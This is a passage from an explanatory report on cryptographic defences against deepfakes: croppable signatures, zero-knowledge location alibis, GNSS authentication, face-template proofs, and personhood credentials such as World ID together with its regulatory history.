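The larger drawback is that any edit other than a crop breaks the signature, and even a crop has to follow the edges of the blocks. The check therefore fails if a social media platform compresses Ana's picture again. Perazzo and colleagues say that designing a compact signature that survives both cropping and compression is an open problem. Croppable signatures would therefore work better for pictures on a website that a newspaper controls than for pictures that people share on Facebook.

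### Answering an altered photograph

Proofs of edits work best when someone made a fake from a real, signed photograph. Suppose the blogger posts a picture of Ana taking an envelope of cash from the contractor on a building site. He made it from a photograph a colleague took, in which the contractor is handing her a clipboard. The colleague still has the signed original but does not want to publish it because his young son is standing next to Ana.

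The colleague can give Ana a crop that leaves out the boy but shows the clipboard, both pairs of hands and some of their sleeves, along with a proof that the crop is unaltered. The sleeves have exactly the same folds in both pictures, so both must come from the same moment, and the contractor cannot have been holding out a clipboard and an envelope in the same hand. Without the proof, the blogger could claim that Ana had painted the clipboard into an ordinary crop.

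The crop has to overlap with the fake enough for people to recognise that both come from the same photograph. A close-up of the clipboard alone would protect everyone's privacy but could come from any meeting. If the boy were holding Ana's sleeve, the colleague might have to choose between a convincing crop and his son's privacy.

A sceptic could still suggest that Ana edited the blogger's picture, displayed it on a screen and photographed the screen with a signing camera. Datta and colleagues leave this attack outside the scope of their system, but suggest checking whether the recorded focal length fits the scene. Cropping makes the trick harder to spot, since the edge of the screen might be in the hidden part. A trusted time-stamp helps more if it shows that the camera signed the original before the blogger posted his picture, because Ana would then have had to fake her answer before she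 knew about the accusation.

The blogger can also prove that a misleading crop comes from a genuine photo. Datta and colleagues give the example of someone who crops Alice out of a photograph with Bob and then claims that Bob was alone. The blogger could take a genuine picture of a meeting of ten people and crop out everyone but Ana and the contractor, so that they seem to be meeting in private. His proof would be valid, and readers would know that he had cropped the picture, but not that eight people were missing.

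### What a proven crop still reveals

People may recognise the clinic from chairs or floor tiles that remain in the cropped photo. The data that comes with a proof can also give away information.

In VerITAS, the published picture keeps the original's time and location, so publishing Ana's waiting-room photograph would reveal the clinic's coordinates. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes replacing such details with proofs about them.

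The phone's public key could link Ana's pictures. VIMz can hide the key by proving that it is on a list of approved cameras' keys. With about a million keys on the list, this takes four seconds on a laptop.

ZK-IMG and VIMz publish the hash of the hidden original. If Ana posts one crop of a photograph under her own name and another under a pseudonym, anyone can see that the hashes match. Naveh and Tromer point out the same weakness in PhotoProof and suggest adding random data before hashing, but people can still compare the hashes. To prevent that, the proof has to keep the hash secret too.

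**Rounding errors.** Greiner and colleagues found that VerITAS publishes the rounding error for each pixel in a greyscale picture, which might let someone reconstruct the original colours quite accurately. In the four-pixel example, more than 100,000 colours would give a grey value of 124, but only about 110 of them would remain if the proof also revealed the exact value, 124.2. HyperVerITAS keeps the errors secret and proves only that they are small.

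A croppable signature always reveals the size of the full photo and the crop's position in it. Each photo also has its own public key, so anyone who sees two crops of the same photo can link them.

### When no crop can help

The camera must have signed the original when it took the picture. The woman whose classmate made AI nudes from a photograph of her and her friends would be a good candidate for this method if the phone had signed the photograph in 2024. A proven crop could show her dress against the same background and leave her friends out. She would also need the original file, or help from whoever has it. A target is unlikely to get either if the forger took the picture.

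A fake that AI generated from scratch has no original to crop. This is true of the undated nude, and of the hotel video if the blogger made it only from a written description. Ana could publish a crop of her waiting-room photograph and prove it genuine, but that would give people an alibi to weigh against the video rather than show them what the blogger had changed.

Even if he altered real hotel footage, the proof would be slow to make, because these systems were built for still pictures. VIMz takes about three minutes on a laptop to prove that one frame was cropped, at 1280 × 720 pixels. A ten-second video at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so proving the crop for all of them would take more than 15 hours.

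Sometimes the private part of a photo is also the evidence needed to disprove a fabrication. If someone altered a real intimate photograph of a woman to add a tattoo, the crop that would disprove the tattoo would show her bare skin. In Ana's waiting-room photograph, the clinic's sign is the best evidence that she was not at the hotel. Once she removes it, the proof shows only that a real camera photographed her on a plastic chair at 21:04, which could have happened at the hotel.

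## Proving you were elsewhere without saying where

If Ana's cropped photograph shows only a plastic chair, sceptics will ask where the chair was. Her phone recorded the coordinates, but publishing them would reveal that she was at the clinic. She needs to prove that she was far from the hotel without saying where she was.

### Life logs sold as alibis

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) predicted that companies would sell "immutable life logs". Customers would carry devices that recorded their movements, surroundings and perhaps messages, and the company would store the record so that nobody could alter it. If a fake appeared, the company would certify where the customer had been. It would also need agreements with social media platforms, because a victim alone can rarely get an alibi to everyone who saw the fake.

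The most likely buyers were politicians, celebrities and others whose careers depend on their reputations. Chesney and Citron doubted that many people would choose to give up so much privacy, but they thought employers might require it of some staff. An employer could use the same records to protect itself against fakes and to catch misconduct, much as police forces do with body cameras. If Ana's council did this, a database that the council pays for would contain a record of her clinic visit before anyone had accused her of anything.

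Chesney and Citron warned that the social harm would be "profound". People who refused to keep a log would look as if they had something to hide, the unraveling that Peppet described, and they would still appear in the logs of everyone around them. The company would be tempted to sell the data it held. Police would probably need a warrant, but with one they could come across unrelated offences. Chesney and Citron left open whether widespread logging would do more good than harm.

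Kristen Eichensehr, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, added that log companies would be prime targets for hackers. A hacker who could alter the records could destroy a real alibi or create a false one.

### Alibis that stay sealed

Davis, Chen and Franklin (2012) had already proposed a more private design in *Privacy-Preserving Alibi Systems*. The paper begins with a Bronx man and his brother who escaped murder charges in 2008 after using a MetroCard, New York's transit card, to support their claim that they were miles from the crime. Few people know in advance which journey they will need as an alibi, and someone who turns off tracking to hide a long lunch from an employer cannot create the missing record later.

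Davis and colleagues therefore let people collect alibis all day without identifying themselves. Suppose Ana passes a railway station that takes part:

1. Her phone writes down her identity, the time and the place, and signs the statement.
2. It seals the signed statement in a commitment and sends only the commitment to the station.
3. The station adds its own record of the time and place, signs the result and sends it back. It learns that somebody was there, but not who.
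4. If someone accuses Ana, she opens the commitment for a judge, who checks that the identity is hers and that the two records of time and place agree.

Opening one of Ana's alibis does not help anyone find her others, even if several stations compare their data. In a second version, a stranger's phone can act as the witness. The stranger stays anonymous until he agrees to help, but Ana has to tell him who she is first, and he may still refuse.

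Sealing an alibi took 0.28 seconds on a Motorola Droid, an early Android phone. Each alibi would take up a little over 500 bytes, so if Ana made one every five minutes, she would need roughly 60 MB of storage a year.

Two friends could still collude on a false alibi, and anyone who obtained Ana's secret key could create alibis in her name. Davis and colleagues compare such collusion to perjury and leave the judge to decide which witnesses to trust. But the judge also learns where Ana was. The researchers considered hiding the witness with a zero-knowledge proof, but rejected the idea because nobody can assess an alibi from an unknown witness. That objection is much weaker if the witness is Ana's own phone, made by a known manufacturer, and the proof hides only the place.

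### Replacing a location with a proof about it

Awan and Collomosse developed a method of this kind for photographs with C2PA manifests. C2PA already lets Ana delete her location, but then the manifest no longer supports any claim about where she was. Their alternative, *soft redaction*, puts a proof in place of the missing fact:

1. Software reads the location from the manifest that the camera signed.
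2. It makes a zero-knowledge proof that the location meets a predicate, such as "within 50 km of this town hall".
3. It deletes the location but leaves the signed hash of it in the manifest.
4. It attaches the proof in a new manifest.

The predicates they tested are all about distance. For two points on the globe, the standard *haversine* formula first calculates an intermediate value *a*, then the distance *d*:

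*a* = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ<sub>1</sub> · cos φ<sub>2</sub> · sin²(Δλ/2)

*d* = 2*r* · arcsin(√*a*)

Here φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub> are the latitudes, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and *r* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. Since *d* rises whenever *a* rises, the proof can skip the second line. To show that a photograph came from within a distance *D* of the public point, it shows that *a* is no greater than the threshold

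*a*\* = sin²(*D*/2*r*).

That still leaves some sines and cosines, and a proof system can only add and multiply. Awan and Collomosse replace them with *Chebyshev polynomials*, which approximate a curve using powers of *x* and spread the error fairly evenly over the whole range. The textbook series for a sine, *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120, is almost exact near zero but off by 0.0045 at 90 degrees. A Chebyshev approximation that also stops at the fifth power is off by at most about 0.0001.

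They tried several versions on 20,000 random pairs of points. In 99% of cases the error in the distance was no larger than this:

| Method | City (50 km) | Region (300 km) | Country (1,500 km) | Continent (8,000 km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the Earth as flat | 0.2 m | 51 m | 7.8 km | 3,173 km |
| Chebyshev, third power | 1.4 km | 8.1 km | 44 km | 405 km |
| Chebyshev, fifth power | 36 m | 214 m | 1.1 km | 7.6 km |
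| Chebyshev, seventh power | 0.1 m | 0.8 m | 6.8 m | 62 m |
| Chebyshev, ninth power | 4 mm | 2 cm | 10 cm | 60 cm |

They chose the fifth power, which keeps the error below 0.1% of the distance at every scale and needs fewer equations than the higher powers. On a laptop, a 768-byte proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check.

These figures probably leave out the check that the hidden coordinates match the hash the camera signed. The measured proof consists of 334 equations, whereas hashing even a short text with SHA-256, a usual choice in C2PA, takes tens of thousands. Without that check, Ana could enter the coordinates of Tokyo. Adding it should be feasible, since Frigo and shelat's driving-licence proof already checks hashes and signatures on a phone.

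### Choosing a proof system

Awan and Collomosse compared three widely used proof systems on a simpler distance check with 73 equations.

| System | Trusted setup | Proof size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | A new one for each predicate | 256 bytes | 0.29 s to make |
| PLONK | One for all predicates up to a certain size | 768 bytes | 0.22 s to check |
| Bulletproofs | None | 1,056 bytes | About 1.5 s to check |

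They picked PLONK. Bulletproofs take longer to check as the predicate grows, which would burden a publisher with a large archive. Groth16 is fast and compact, but whoever runs its setup creates secret numbers and must destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. If answering a new type of accusation required a new setup, the blogger could ask who had run it and whether they were friends of Ana's.

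Awan and Collomosse cite an earlier system that works with regions instead of distances. In *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs*, Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues use a hexagonal grid of the Earth, developed by Uber, to prove that a hidden location lies in a particular hexagon. The hexagons come in 16 sizes, from larger than most countries to about a square metre.

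A tiny rounding error can move a person near the edge of one hexagon into the next. Ernstberger and colleagues therefore reproduced inside the proof the *floating-point* arithmetic that computers normally use for decimals. When they rounded numbers to six decimal places instead, most of their tests failed on the smaller hexagons. Their most precise floating-point version passed every test. Making a proof with Groth16 took about a third of a second on either a server or a mid-range Android phone, and checking one took about 1.5 milliseconds.

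They also use the hexagons for a proximity test. Bob proves which hexagon he is in, and Alice measures the distance from herself to its nearest edge. She may learn that Bob is nowhere near her, which is the kind of conclusion Ana wants people to reach. But Ana would have to name her hexagon. A hexagon of 12,000 km², a standard size, would hide the clinic among many towns but still show everyone which region she had visited. Proving only her distance from the hotel would reveal less.

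### Ana's alibi

Ana's phone signed its location at 20:50 on 3 March, ten minutes before the time in the hotel video. She was 400 km from the hotel and wants to prove that she was at least 100 km away. Awan and Collomosse's proofs show that a place is *within* some distance of a public point, so she needs the reverse inequality. They did not test this adaptation of their method.

The public point is the hotel. The proof calculates *a* from the hotel's coordinates and Ana's hidden ones, and compares it with the threshold for 100 km:

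*a* = sin²(400 / 12,742) ≈ 0.000985

*a*\* = sin²(100 / 12,742) ≈ 0.0000616

The condition is now *a* ≥ *a*\*. Ana's value is 16 times the threshold, so the approximation error matters little at this distance. The designers could set the threshold at 102 km so that rounding could not help a guilty person who was 99 km away.

Subtraction needs more care because a proof system's numbers run in a circle, like the hours on a clock, where 2 minus 5 is 9. If Ana had been in the hotel, *a* − *a*\* would be negative, but the proof system would treat it as an enormous positive number. The proof must therefore also show that the difference lies in the range that real distances can produce. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (Ootani, 2026) describes a prototype that lacked a proper check, so people could "prove" they were near a place from any distance.

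If the proof is sound, readers know that Ana was at least 100 km from the hotel at 20:50, so she would have had to travel at least 600 km/h to get there by 21:00. Frequent location records let her reveal less. If her last signed location had been from 19:30, she could have driven 100 km by 21:00, so she would have needed to prove a greater distance.

The threshold *a*\* also equals the share of the Earth's surface within 100 km of the hotel. Readers can therefore rule out only about 0.006% of the planet, which tells them almost nothing about the clinic. But they also learn that Ana was out of town that evening, which could be awkward if she had told her manager she was ill in bed.

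Ana must also stop other people from using her proof. If it shows only that *someone's* phone was far from the hotel, the building contractor could copy it and offer it as his own alibi. Ootani studied this problem in an app that unlocks digital content at particular places. A proof made for one item could unlock another at the same spot, but building the item's identity into the proof prevented this and took no measurable extra time. Ana's proof should likewise include her name, the date and the video it rebuts. Her digital driving licence could supply the name if its issuer had tied it to a key in the same phone.

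### Faked locations

This mathematics starts from coordinates the phone signed, which may be false. Ootani notes that a person can fake them with software on the phone or a radio transmitter that imitates satellite signals.

Innocent people's phones can record false locations too. The European Commission (2025) reported that a growing number of satellite navigation users, including airlines, experience errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. If the hotel were in one of those areas, the blogger could reasonably ask whether interference had affected Ana's phone.

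Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has offered a partial defence since 24 July 2025. Its satellites broadcast their orbits and the time, and a service called OSNMA adds codes that let a receiver check that this information came from Galileo. A satellite sends each code shortly before the key needed to check it, so a forger cannot calculate the code in time. The codes also make the signals unpredictable and therefore harder to replay, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page from EUSPA, the EU's space agency. Using OSNMA does not reduce Ana's privacy, because her phone only receives signals and does not send the satellites her location.

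But her phone calculates her location from the time each signal takes to arrive, and OSNMA does not authenticate those arrival times. Someone could still shift the result by delaying genuine signals by the right amounts. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document* (2025) states that the service cannot guarantee the position a receiver calculates, and that there are no plans to certify receivers.

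OSNMA is designed to protect an honest receiver from an outside attacker, but sceptics suspect Ana herself. She could ask a friend near the clinic to record the signals and forward them to her in the hotel. Ernstberger and colleagues call this an open problem, because the phone would have to receive the signals and make the proof in a single step that nobody could split between two places. They also estimate that the main OSNMA signature check would need about four million equations with their software, compared with roughly 25,000 for the location proof.

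Few phone users can rely on OSNMA yet. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that newly registered EU trucks and buses have needed it in their tachographs since December 2025, but that wearables and other mass-market devices have had limited access. A planned Galileo service will authenticate the ranging signal as well as the data, which should make delays harder to hide.

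Other evidence can come from nearby devices. Ernstberger and colleagues suggest using Apple's "Find My" network, in which strangers' devices report where they picked up a lost device's Bluetooth signal. Only the owner can read these reports, and a proof could show that several of them agree. Ana's phone could instead send a list of nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks to a location service, and a third party could confirm that the service's answer was genuine, but the service would learn where she was.

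*Location Privacy via Private Proximity Testing* (Narayanan, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2011) proposed "location tags", which a phone derives from its surroundings, such as the traffic on local Wi-Fi networks. This traffic changes constantly, so someone in the hotel could not guess what a phone near the clinic would have picked up. But a checker would need a trustworthy recording from the same place to compare with Ana's, and asking for it might reveal the place.

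### The clock and the diary

Ana could also have recorded a genuine location with a false time. If she was at the clinic at noon, she could have set her phone's clock forward to 20:50, signed the record and then travelled to the hotel.

A trusted time-stamp from 20:51 would not expose this. As with Apple's Reference Image, the record also needs something that nobody could have known much earlier. OSNMA's unpredictable codes could provide it without an internet connection, as long as trustworthy hardware put them into the record. A code from 20:49 and a time-stamp from 20:51 would make Ana's claim of 20:50 hard to dispute.

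Ana would need to have started recording before she knew she would need an alibi. Her phone would have to sign its location every few minutes, every day, creating a small private version of Chesney and Citron's life log. No company holds this log, so it cannot leak in a breach that exposes millions of customers. But an abusive partner might demand to see it, and if Ana sued the blogger, his lawyers could ask a court to make her hand over the entry for that evening. Deleting old entries would limit the risk, but a forger could then choose a date for which she no longer had a record.

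### Tying the phone to a face

Ana might also have lent her phone to her sister. Awan and Collomosse's proof for faces could help with this, though they designed it for a proposed register in which people state how others may use their likeness. The register would keep each person's face template hidden, because a leaked template could help others track or impersonate that person.

A company that wanted to use a picture would calculate a second template from the face in it. The register would then prove that the two were close:

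(*q*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>1</sub>)² + (*q*<sub>2</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>)² + … + (*q*<sub>512</sub> − *v*<sub>512</sub>)² ≤ *D*²

The *q* values are the hidden template, the *v* values come from the picture, and *D* is the largest difference that still counts as a match. Making a proof took nearly seven seconds because it involves squaring 512 differences, although it doesn't require approximating any sines or cosines. Checking the proof took about a third of a second.

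An adaptation for Ana's alibi would have her phone photograph its user at 20:50, calculate a face template from the photo and sign it together with the location. She could later prove that this hidden template matched one that anyone could calculate from her published portrait. People would learn that the phone had been in front of a face like hers, without seeing the photo or the waiting room behind her.

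How convincing this is depends on the face recognition software. Awan and Collomosse tested five models on 6,000 pairs of photographs, setting each threshold so that the model wrongly accepted strangers as often as it wrongly rejected the right person. The best model made each mistake 1.2% of the time and the worst 10.2%. Even the best would accept about one in 85 pairs of different people as the same person, and it would probably accept a sister more often than a stranger. She might also fool the software by holding a photograph of Ana up to the camera, unless the phone measured depth or detected movement.

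Regular selfies would also make Ana's private diary much more sensitive. The phone could instead sign a note each time her face unlocked it, which would record far less. But some phones let a second face unlock them, so the note would not always identify Ana.

The same calculation can stop a forger from attaching a genuine photograph's manifest to a fake. If a service finds lost manifests by watermark, the blogger could copy the watermark from one of Ana's signed photographs onto a frame of the hotel video. Anyone who looked up the frame would then find her phone's valid signature. Awan and Collomosse compare a hidden fingerprint of the original picture with the fingerprint of the picture under inspection. Using the best fingerprint model, they detected all 2,000 of their simulated attacks, but with a general-purpose image model they detected only 21%.

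### When the accusation moves

After Ana publishes her proof, the blogger can say that the camera's clock was wrong and that the video is from 4 March. If she lives in the same city as the hotel, she was probably at home that evening, perhaps 3 km away. She could prove that she was at least 1 km from the hotel, but she could cycle 1 km in about four minutes, so she would need a record from almost exactly the minute the video was made. Her first alibi was strong only because she happened to be far away. If the blogger gives no date, she would have to account for every evening on which the video could have been made.

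The blogger can also keep the time and change the place. Suppose he posts a second fake that shows Ana at 21:00 on 3 March in a restaurant 20 km from the clinic. She answered the first video with a 100 km proof, so people expect another. She can't make one, because she was within 100 km of the restaurant. If she stays silent, he has a good idea of which region to search. If she offers a 10 km proof instead, the smaller distance is also a clue. He can learn about her location from how she responds to his fakes, even if all of them are false and all her answers are true.

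Awan and Collomosse warn that if a service lets people ask for proofs about any place they like, the answers can together narrow down where someone was, just as repeated questions can narrow down a birth date. If every question halved the remaining area, 29 answers would narrow the Earth's surface to about one square kilometre.

Ana can limit the damage by always using the same distance, such as 100 km, and by refusing to answer more than one accusation about the same evening. The second rule works only if she announces it before the restaurant video appears, because otherwise her refusal will look like an answer.

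## Proof that an account or caller is a real person

The blogger could also run 5,000 accounts that share his restaurant video and ask why Ana won't answer, making his own demand look like public opinion. *Proof of personhood* is a method for showing that an account belongs to a real, and usually unique, human without revealing the person's name. A platform could use it to limit how many accounts he controls. A related check can help someone on a video call show that she is not a deepfake.

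### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a credential that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. They rely on AI being unable to turn up somewhere in person or to forge well-made cryptography. Such a system has to meet two requirements:

- **Credential limit.** An issuer gives each person at most one credential and checks for earlier ones at enrolment. Credentials expire, or holders regularly prove that they still have a right to them, so that selling or stealing one is less useful.
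- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** The issuer keeps as little identifying information as it can. A service learns only that someone holds a valid credential and, if she agrees, that she has not used it there before. Nobody can connect her activity at different services through the credential, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body decides who counts as a person online. Ana could then hold a few credentials, but not thousands.

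They leave the choice of cryptography open. In one common design, Ana would enrol and use her credential like this:

1. She shows the issuer some evidence, such as a passport.
2. The issuer checks that it has not already given her a credential.
3. Her wallet app picks a long secret number and sends the issuer a commitment to it. The issuer signs the commitment without learning the number.
4. When a forum asks for proof, the wallet gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a signed secret, as other anonymous credentials do.
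5. The wallet also sends a code made from the secret and the forum's name. If the forum already has that code on file, it refuses to open another account.

Ana can repeat the last two steps at other services without enrolling again.

### A different code for each service

The code has to be the same every time Ana visits the forum and different everywhere else. One way to achieve this is to turn the service's name into a number *h* and calculate

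*c* = *h*<sup>*s*</sup> mod *p*

where *s* is Ana's secret, *p* is a public prime number, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Suppose *p* is 23, the forum's number is 5 and a video site's number is 7.

| Person | Secret | Code at the forum | Code at the video site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| The building contractor | 9 | 11 | 15 |

If Ana tries to register at the forum again, her wallet produces the same code, 8. She cannot send a made-up number, because the zero-knowledge proof also shows that the code comes from the signed secret. If the forum and the video site compare lists, nothing connects the 8 on one to the 4 on the other. Anyone could try all the possible secrets with a prime this small, so real systems use numbers large enough to make that impractical.

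A service can also allow each person a few accounts. If the limit is three, the wallet adds a 1, 2 or 3 to the forum's name before calculating the code, and proves that it used one of those numbers without revealing which. Ana can get three codes but not a fourth, and nobody can link the three to each other.

The formula protects this privacy only if the wallet checks that each name really belongs to the service asking for a code. Otherwise, two companies could ask under the same name and receive the same code. Anyone who steals Ana's secret can also calculate her code for every service and look for her accounts. If she loses the secret because her phone breaks, the issuer can sign a new one, but she then gets new codes and can register everywhere a second time. If the issuer refuses, she is locked out permanently.

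The codes also do not prevent ordinary tracking. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that websites can still recognise people by their browsers, and that a dishonest service could ask Ana to upload her passport on the pretext of renewing her credential.

### What people reveal when they enrol

With a personhood credential, Ana shows her passport once, to the issuer, and websites see only codes. She might otherwise send a photograph of the passport to 20 websites. The issuer must still keep enough information about her to notice if she applies for a second credential. The amount depends on how it checks for duplicates.

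| Method | Example | What the person reveals | How someone might get two credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | A credential based on a passport | Name, date of birth, document number | A second passport or a corrupt official |
| Iris scan | World ID | Images of the eyes and face | Fooling the scanner |
| Vouching by acquaintances | BrightID, Proof of Humanity | Social connections, or a video of the face | Friends who vouch for an invented person |
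| Meeting in person | "Pseudonym parties" | A face, to the people present | An organiser who hands out extras |

Government documents are the easiest starting point where most people have them, and the state has often already checked the holder's identity. But a person with two nationalities may have two passports, so it is safer to use a number issued only once to each person. India's Aadhaar identity system also uses biometrics to look for duplicates, collecting a face photograph, scans of both irises and ten fingerprints.

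Vouching requires no official documents. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) reviewed existing systems. BrightID analyses who is connected to whom, and some of its users complained that they could not find enough people to connect with. Proof of Humanity asks for a video, and Ide and Sharma found publicly accessible videos that showed faces clearly, which is a drawback for someone worried about deepfakes.

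Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed pseudonym parties in 2008. Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of a set of simultaneous meetings and receives one token on leaving. Since nobody can be in two places at once, the organisers don't need names or biometrics. This method reveals the least of the four, but people would have to attend again whenever their tokens expired, which is hard for anyone who is ill, works shifts or lives far away.

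### World ID and the iris code

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known attempt to provide proof of personhood worldwide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity runs it. *Personhood credentials* had two OpenAI employees among its lead authors, but it does not recommend any particular system and notes that biometrics are optional.

*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes World's scanner, the Orb, as a metal sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a string of bits called an *iris code*, and World checks whether a similar code is already on file. If not, the person gets a World ID. A signed copy of the face image goes to the person's phone, and the Orb deletes the originals by default, according to longform.social.

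The same article calls the iris code a cryptographic hash, which is misleading. Two scans of one eye always differ a little, so an iris code has to work more like a perceptual hash. Someone who stole a code could compare it with a new scan of the same person.

World therefore splits each code among several parties so that none holds a readable copy. In a simplified version with two servers and eight-bit codes, server A gets random bits. Server B gets a 1 wherever the real code differs from A's bits and a 0 wherever it matches.

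| | Stored code | New scan | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A's piece | 0110 1101 | 0001 1100 | 0111 0001 |
| Server B's piece | 1101 1111 | 1010 1010 | 0111 0101 |
| Both pieces combined | 1011 0010 | 1011 0110 | 0000 0100 |

Each server compares its own two pieces, which look random on their own. The servers then combine only their results, and the last column shows that the codes differ in one bit out of eight, so the scans are probably of the same eye. Neither server ever holds a whole code. More advanced methods also hide which bits differ and reveal only whether the two codes are close enough to match.

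Parties that conspire, or a hacker who breaks into all of them, can put the codes back together. However well the parties protect the codes, the system must still be able to recognise Ana's eyes to stop her from enrolling twice.

### What regulators have objected to

World gave many people its cryptocurrency, WLD, in return for an iris scan, and several authorities have decided that this made the people's consent invalid. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, as Torpey recounts. In October, the Philippine privacy commission told World to stop, calling the tokens "undue influence". World planned to appeal, according to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*.

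Thailand ordered World to delete 1.2 million iris scans in November 2025, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). World stopped scanning there but admitted no wrongdoing and said it had followed local rules, according to Invezz's *Thailand asks Worldcoin to suspend operations and delete all user data* (2025).

Colombia has gone furthest. Its regulator ordered the permanent closure of World's data operations in October 2025 and rejected the companies' appeal on 18 June 2026. Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation and Tools for Humanity's* describes that decision as final. According to Moss's *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation* (2026), the regulator also warned that the ruling binds any foreign firm that processes Colombians' data.

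In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" and ordered World to stop.

The European dispute is partly about whether an iris code can be anonymous. EU data-protection law does not cover anonymous data, so people have no right to have it deleted. Bavaria's regulator, which leads EU supervision of World, concluded in December 2024 that the project posed "fundamental data protection risks", according to Biometric Update's *World pauses German operations for Orb update amid regulatory faceoff*. World replied that it needs "a clear definition around anonymization", as reported in Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*.

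World reasonably argues that splitting an iris code protects people far better than storing it whole. But data is hard to call anonymous when its purpose is to recognise the same person again. Deletion is also a problem for any system like this, because if World erased every trace of Ana's irises, she could enrol again and get a second World ID.

World has been trying to return to Spain since 2024, when the regulator gave it 72 hours to stop collecting data. The company sued, saying it had operated lawfully, according to Blockworks. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), the Spanish regulator's latest warning, begins with an email of 23 January 2026 in which Tools for Humanity described changes to its operations there. The regulator issued the warning on 13 February, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026)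 explains that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law. The company still postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

World kept expanding elsewhere. By October 2026 it was offering to put Orbs in its clients' offices.

### Interviews with possible users

In October 2024 Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, most of them in the United States or Europe, about personhood credentials. In each 90-minute interview, the participant watched a short explanatory video and discussed how they might use a credential in six situations, including opening a bank account, joining a social network and applying for a job. Participants then sketched their own designs and filled in a survey.

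Several people liked the idea because bots were already causing them problems. One woman earned money from online studies and suspected that bots were taking spots she could have filled. A man who played shooting games was tired of playing against bots.

Participants were more doubtful about the iris scan. One had heard of World ID but preferred to stay with email, because she knew what an email provider kept about her. She also said she would have to travel to reach an Orb.

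In the survey, people mostly preferred government documents as evidence for a credential and trusted governments most to issue one. Social media was an exception, and one participant did not want a government credential there because it would add another layer of surveillance. For AI chatbots, the most popular evidence was a phone number, which would defeat the purpose because one person can easily get several.

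When Ide and Sharma asked how to stop people from sharing or selling credentials, participants suggested regular face or fingerprint checks, limits on where a credential works, and a video interview in which the applicant shows the whole room. These would make cheating harder, but every check would reduce the privacy the credential is supposed to provide.

The sample was small and unusual. About two thirds of the participants had a background in technology, and 87% had a degree. They also discussed imagined situations, so the study is better evidence of what worries people than of how many would enrol.

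### Checking a caller on video

In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. World ID for Zoom, which became generally available to business customers on 18 October 2026, is meant to prevent this kind of fraud.

The tool compares three pictures of the caller's face: the signed image from the Orb, a live selfie taken in World's app, and a frame from the Zoom video. If all three match, everyone in the meeting sees a badge on the caller's picture. The Next Web (2026) reports that the comparison runs on the caller's device, and that World says no personal data leaves the phone. Unlike a deepfake detector, the tool does not look for flaws in the video, so it should not become less reliable just because generators improve.

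Suppose Ana's manager calls a video meeting about the hotel video, and the blogger joins it using a deepfake of her face. He has his own World ID, but the Orb photographed his real face, so the frame from the call does not match that photo. If he showed his own face and typed "Ana" as his name, he could get a badge, because the badge marks what Zoom calls a "Verified Human" and does not confirm the name beside it. The tool therefore gives much more protection to colleagues who know what Ana looks like than to strangers.

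The badge also normally stays on a Zoom account for 24 hours after a check, and employers can extend that to 30 days. Somebody who took over Ana's account in the afternoon might therefore appear with a badge she had earned in the morning. For an important call, it would be wiser to ask for a new check. Hosts can make people pass one in a waiting room before they enter, and participants can ask one another for one during the call, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings*.

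It is too early to judge how well this works in practice. Torpey notes that some of the first firms to try it, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's tokens, and that World had not named any bank as a customer.

The check is useful only to people in the meeting. A recording of Ana's call doesn't offer the same proof, because a forger can draw a badge on a fake video. A badge would have helped Benjamin Netanyahu convince a journalist on a live call in March 2026, but probably not the people watching clips of him on social media.

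### Limiting fake accounts

Personhood credentials are more useful against the blogger's 5,000 accounts. Suppose a platform accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one verified account per credential. He can open three verified accounts on his own. To verify all 5,000, he would need 1,666 other people to lend him all their credentials.

This helps Ana only if the platform treats unverified accounts differently, for example by ranking them lower or letting users hide them. It could also suspend an abusive account and block its code. The blogger could come back with his other two credentials, but after that he would have none left.

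Bots can also flood official consultations. Adler and colleagues mention that bots submitted nearly 18 million comments in 2017, when an American regulator was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. Limiting the number of comments per person would have made that far harder, and people could still have commented without giving their names.

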